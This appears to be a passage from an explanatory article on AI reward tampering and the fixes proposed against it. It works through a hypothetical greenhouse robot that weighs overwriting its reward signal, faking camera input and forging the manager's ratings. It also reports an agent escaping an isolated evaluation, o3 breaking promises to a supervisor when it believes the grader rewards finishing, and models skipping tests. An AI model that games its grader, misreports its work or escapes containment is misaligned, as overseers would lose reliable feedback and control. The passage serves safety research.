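In the table, "closed" means that a planning agent can't use the route, or has no reason to, as long as the condition in the cell holds. "Reduced" means that tampering yields less reward or succeeds less often. "Open" means that the fix alone does not affect the route. "Input data" covers false observations sent through software, and "sensors" covers physical manipulation.

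| Fix | Signal | Function | Input data | Sensors | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Closed while the barrier holds | Closed while the barrier holds | Reduced: protects stored data, not what the agent itself submits | Open if the agent can reach the sensor or the scene | Reduced: protects the records, not the people |
| Current-function optimisation | Closed if the agent plans with a model of the world | Closed for a TI-ignoring agent if the function is private and state-based | Open | Open | Reduced: a TI-ignoring agent corrupts feedback only as a by-product |
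| History-based or belief-based reward | Open | Open | Closed if the function can recognise real success in the history or beliefs | Closed on the same condition | Open |
| Extra sensors | Open | Open | Reduced until the agent can falsify every reading | Reduced until the agent can falsify every reading | Reduced if the people judging see the extra readings |
| Decoupled feedback | Open | Open | Reduced if people elsewhere can report what is really happening | Closed if enough readings are independent and the fault stays in one place | Reduced if some feedback stays beyond the agent's influence |
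| Direct or counterfactual learning | Closed if the agent plans with a model of the world | Closed if the agent judges plans by its current way of learning | Open | Open | Closed if the model of the user, or the prediction of what the default policy would have led to, is right |

Current-function optimisation closes the function route only for a TI-ignoring agent. A TI-considering agent may block its designers' corrections to the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues count blocking them as tampering too.

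### Why the gaps are where they are

A history-based reward function can't penalize its own replacement afterward, because the replacement now computes the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the original function can at most withhold the reward for the step on which the agent makes the edit.

Penalties learned from people have the same limit. Everitt and Hutter argue that good enough decoupled feedback could in principle teach a reward model to penalise every kind of corruption except replacing the reward model or its signal, because the hacked reward overrides that penalty. Under current-function optimisation the penalty still applies, because the agent scores the replacement with its current reward function.

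The same function still gives a high score to a false picture of a clean floor. A locked grader also depends on the input it receives, so an agent can still fool it, as one fooled the judge in the Gaia2 phone simulation.

Human feedback can train the reward model to discount false observations, but only while it reaches the model. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent that controls the feedback channel has in effect removed people from the loop. Something else therefore has to protect the feedback, and neither protection helps if the agent can gain by overwriting the reward model's output.

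### A robot that faces every route

A hypothetical robot has the job of tending the plants in a greenhouse. At each step, a camera takes a picture and a reward model scores it from 0 to 1. The manager's ratings are used to retrain the model. Tending the plants earns the robot 0.7 per step, or 70 over a 100-step episode.

The robot can also tamper with its reward in five ways. Each takes some steps to set up, during which the robot earns nothing, and then earns it 1 per step while the plants die. The table shows the total reward the robot expects from each plan as its designers add fixes, from left to right. A picture of dead plants scores 0.

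| Plan | Set-up steps | No fixes | Current-function optimisation | Isolated picture feed | Two more cameras | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the plants | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Overwrite the signal | 2 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the reward model | 4 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send stored pictures | 6 | 94 | 94 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Put photographs in front of the lenses | 10 for one camera, 40 for three | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
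| Forge the manager's ratings | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no fixes, the robot overwrites the reward signal. Under current-function optimisation, it gains nothing by doing that, replacing the reward model or forging the ratings. The current reward model scores the pictures each plan is predicted to produce, and these show only dead plants. The robot's best plan is then to send stored pictures. When the designers isolate the picture feed, it uses the photograph in front of the lens instead. With both fixes in place, the robot still waters nothing and has lost 8 of its 98 points.

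The extra cameras make tending the plants the best plan, but only because the episode is short. Over m steps, fooling all three cameras earns m − 40 and tending the plants earns 0.7m, so the robot goes back to using photographs in any episode longer than about 133 steps. Belief-based reward removes the incentive to fool the cameras in episodes of any length, because the robot predicts that the plants behind the photographs will be dead. The extra cameras still help under belief-based reward, because the robot's beliefs are limited by what it observes and more cameras let it observe more.

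Because only the present reward model counts, until that model has been updated to reflect the manager's objection to a pesticide, the robot will still use it, even knowing that the manager will object. The designers could have the robot take predicted ratings into account, but if the reward model treats every rating as genuine, forging ratings is worth 80 again. Direct or counterfactual learning lets the robot anticipate the objection without rewarding forgery.

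The other problem is that an agent can corrupt its feedback as a by-product of doing its task, as with AIgov's power cuts. If the fastest way to water the plants floods the path to the terminal where the manager enters ratings, the manager can no longer enter complaints, and the reward model learns that flooding is acceptable. The designers need ratings from someone who can still submit them when the path is flooded.

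### The combined design

Everitt and colleagues combine TI-ignoring current-function optimisation with belief-based reward. At step k the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Bₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Bₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Bₘ; Θₖ),

where Θₖ is the present settings of the reward function and each B is a future belief state, worked out with the predictive model the agent has at step k. Later settings and later predictive models don't appear in the sum, so the agent can't gain by changing either. A false observation helps only if it would mislead the present model, which already contains what the agent knows about its own tampering.

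Except for history-based reward, the fixes that Everitt and colleagues analyse all use one of two methods. The first evaluates future outcomes using the current version of whatever the agent might corrupt, so the agent's aims change whenever the designers update that part. The second, which direct and counterfactual learning use, ties the reward to a hidden quantity that the agent can't influence. This avoids the changing aims but is harder to specify and takes more computation.

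Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for the combined agent "under reasonable assumptions". These are substantial:

- The reward function and the predictive model are private, so they affect the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs keep track of the task.
- Time comes in steps, and it is clear what counts as an action and an observation.
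- The task is fixed, and the agent learns while it is at work. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that train on data gathered beforehand, but they leave the details to later work.

Everitt and Hutter raised a problem with the assumption about actions and observations in 2018. A clever agent could build itself a second set of sensors and motors, use them to do whatever it liked, and feed favourable observations to the original sensors. An idealised agent never considers this as a goal in itself, because it searches only for the best way to use its original actions given its original observations. Everitt and Hutter don't know how to guarantee the same of a real agent. Even the idealised agent may use its original actions to deceive its original sensors.

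The model also leaves out the flooded path. In its equations, each new reward function depends only on the previous one and the intended one, so the agent's actions can't corrupt an update by accident. The design doesn't help if the reward function was wrong from the start, or with side effects that the function ignores.

Everitt and Hutter's earlier blueprint covers feedback in more detail. All four of its designs use current-function optimisation, the original sensors and actions, a person who keeps giving feedback, and decoupled feedback. One design adds a TI-ignoring agent that scores plans with its present reward model. The other three each combine an agent that protects its own aims with either direct learning, a test that rejects plans expected to shift the reward model's beliefs, or counterfactual feedback. Nobody had built these designs at the time, and Everitt and Hutter cautiously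 call the remaining problems "seemingly manageable".

### The case for isolation

Isolation works on any agent, even if no one understands how it makes decisions. This matters for language models because their aims, if they have any, come from training, and their code contains no objective that a developer could replace with the sum above. Locking a grader is ordinary security work, and in the experiments on language-model agents it stopped most tampering with few drawbacks.

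The objection to isolation is that it doesn't remove the agent's incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues don't expect barriers or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The agent can also keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. The agent can also learn from its failures.

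Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that a generally intelligent agent trained on reward would seek power of any kind in order to intervene in how it gets its reward. If so, a stronger barrier would give the agent a reason to acquire more resources before it attacks. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent working with relaxed restrictions got out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into another company's systems.

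That agent was being tested on its hacking ability, so the case is evidence about the barrier and not about what agents want. In the attacks on hardened graders, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded most of the time when it could read the grader's code. Together, these results suggest that the objection applies to current systems as well as distant ones. But the objection doesn't show that developers should rely on the alternative. Everitt and colleagues say the next step is to turn their principles into practical algorithms, and the working version of current-function optimisation that Opryshko and colleagues built in 2026 ran on small gridworlds and simulated robots. Isolation is the fix that developers can apply to language models today. It is weakest for the robot's photographs and the manager's opinions, because developers can't lock these away from the agent.

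### An agent that can't tell reward from what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would tend to intervene in its own reward if it had to learn its goal from what it observes. The designers of such an agent send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent must work out what that was.

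The greenhouse robot could explain its rewards in two ways. The goal may be healthy plants, with the reward providing information about them, or the goal may be to receive the reward itself. As long as the robot tends the plants honestly, both explanations predict the same rewards. The robot can distinguish them by covering the lens with a photograph for one step. If the reward depended on the plants themselves, the robot would receive 0, because the plants behind the photograph are dead. It receives 1 instead, which counts against the first explanation. No observation can count against the second, because it treats whatever reward arrives as the goal.

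A small suspicion is enough to make the experiment worthwhile. Suppose the robot gives the second explanation a probability of 1 per cent. If it is wrong, it loses one step's reward of 0.7. If it is right, it gains an extra 0.3 at every remaining step. The experiment pays if

0.01 × 0.3 × m > 0.99 × 0.7,

which is true whenever more than about 231 steps remain.

Cohen's later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, and it must sensibly weigh the benefits of learning against its drawbacks. It must not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind, and running the experiment must require little sacrifice. The other two assumptions, which concern the aftermath, are that an agent with enough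 ways to act can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that an advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents wherever winning is possible.

Together, the six lead to the conclusion that an agent in control of its reward can always use more resources to protect it. According to the University of Oxford's summary, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. Cohen argues in the essay that the probability of an existential catastrophe is above 35 per cent.

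The fixes challenge the assumption about bias most. A current-function agent that can read its reward function doesn't infer its goal from rewards, so it never has to choose between the two explanations. The difficulty moves to whoever writes or trains that function. A direct learner does infer its goal, but its designers give it a model of the user in which a rating it forged is no evidence of what the user wants. The argument assumes that the agent has no built-in bias of this kind. It therefore doesn't refute direct learning, but it shows how much direct learning depends on the model of the user, which the agent can't check by experience. Cohen and colleagues also discuss short-sightedness, imitation, quantilisation, risk aversion and inferring goals from human behaviour, and have concerns about each.

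### Whether training produces an agent that aims at reward

These routes and fixes concern an agent that plans to get reward or infers its goal from its rewards. A common reply is that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model can reliably earn reward without having any concept of it, because training only reinforces the behaviour that preceded reward.

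In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a video-game level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, so it had acquired neither the designers' goal nor the goal of getting reward.

One critic of Cohen's essay made the related point that an agent can be clever enough to think of tampering without wanting its results. The critic's example is a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but who may refuse them because they would also change what he wants.

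The reply shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable. Whether it happens in practice is a question for experiments, and a difficult one, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do its task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain feature in code and users who prefer its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

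grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the feature) − (how often the second copy does).

The gap will be negative if a model follows its users and positive if it follows its grader. Comparing two copies also cancels out the effect of just reading a lot about the feature.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

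They then tested a more serious case than coding style, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

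The 87 per cent is close to the late version's rate before it read any documents. Learning that honesty was rewarded changed its behaviour the most.

In another example, the late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number and given stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones.

To check the method, it was applied to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. As expected, its mean gap was larger, at 86 points against 33 for the unmodified model. But the strength of the trend in o3 varied between tasks, and none of the versions of o3 tested was the one OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One negative result on a different model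 doesn't overturn the findings on o3, but it is a reason not to assume that every training run has this effect.

*Physics of RL* suggests one reason why runs might differ. In its toy model, reward-seeking competes with habits that earn reward without aiming at it. A habit that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment. Reward-seeking can win in the model even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor. Variety could therefore explain a difference between o3 and Olmo, but the two models differ in many other ways.

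Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test such explanations with measurements, because the debate has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

Even if a model cares about its scores, reward may not be its exact target. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives share the features that make reward-seeking a plausible result of training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that current models often take unintended actions to score well, though somewhat incoherently. We could calculate exactly which route the greenhouse robot would take next, but we can't do the same for these models, because nobody can write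 down the sum they are maximising or be sure there is one.

### Tampering by plan and by habit

Current-function optimisation changes how an agent compares plans, so it can't stop tampering that involves no plan. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 experiments, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about its reward.

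Such a habit can start by accident. Suppose a model skips a test once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader gives it full marks. If each round of training then raises the odds of skipping by 5 per cent, the model will be skipping half its tests after about 190 rounds, without ever having predicted that skipping would raise its reward. Everitt and colleagues say that exploiting a route may not require advanced causal reasoning, since agents often become competent at something before they understand it.

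Whether tampering becomes a habit depends on whether the undeserved reward reaches the training algorithm. Locking the grader throughout training blocks that reward for the routes the lock covers, and decoupled approval weakens the link between taking an action and reinforcing it. Opryshko and colleagues' method goes further by keeping harmful experience out of training altogether. Locking the grader only after training is too late to prevent the habit. The edit no longer raises the score, but no training remains to unteach it, so the model may go on skipping tests for no benefit.

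A reward-seeking model is different, because it would detect that skipping had stopped working and could look for another route, as the greenhouse robot did. Penalising the model in training may not help much. Højmark and colleagues warn that the penalty might teach it only to avoid what the current grader marks down, and leave it as inclined as before to seek a high score from the next one.
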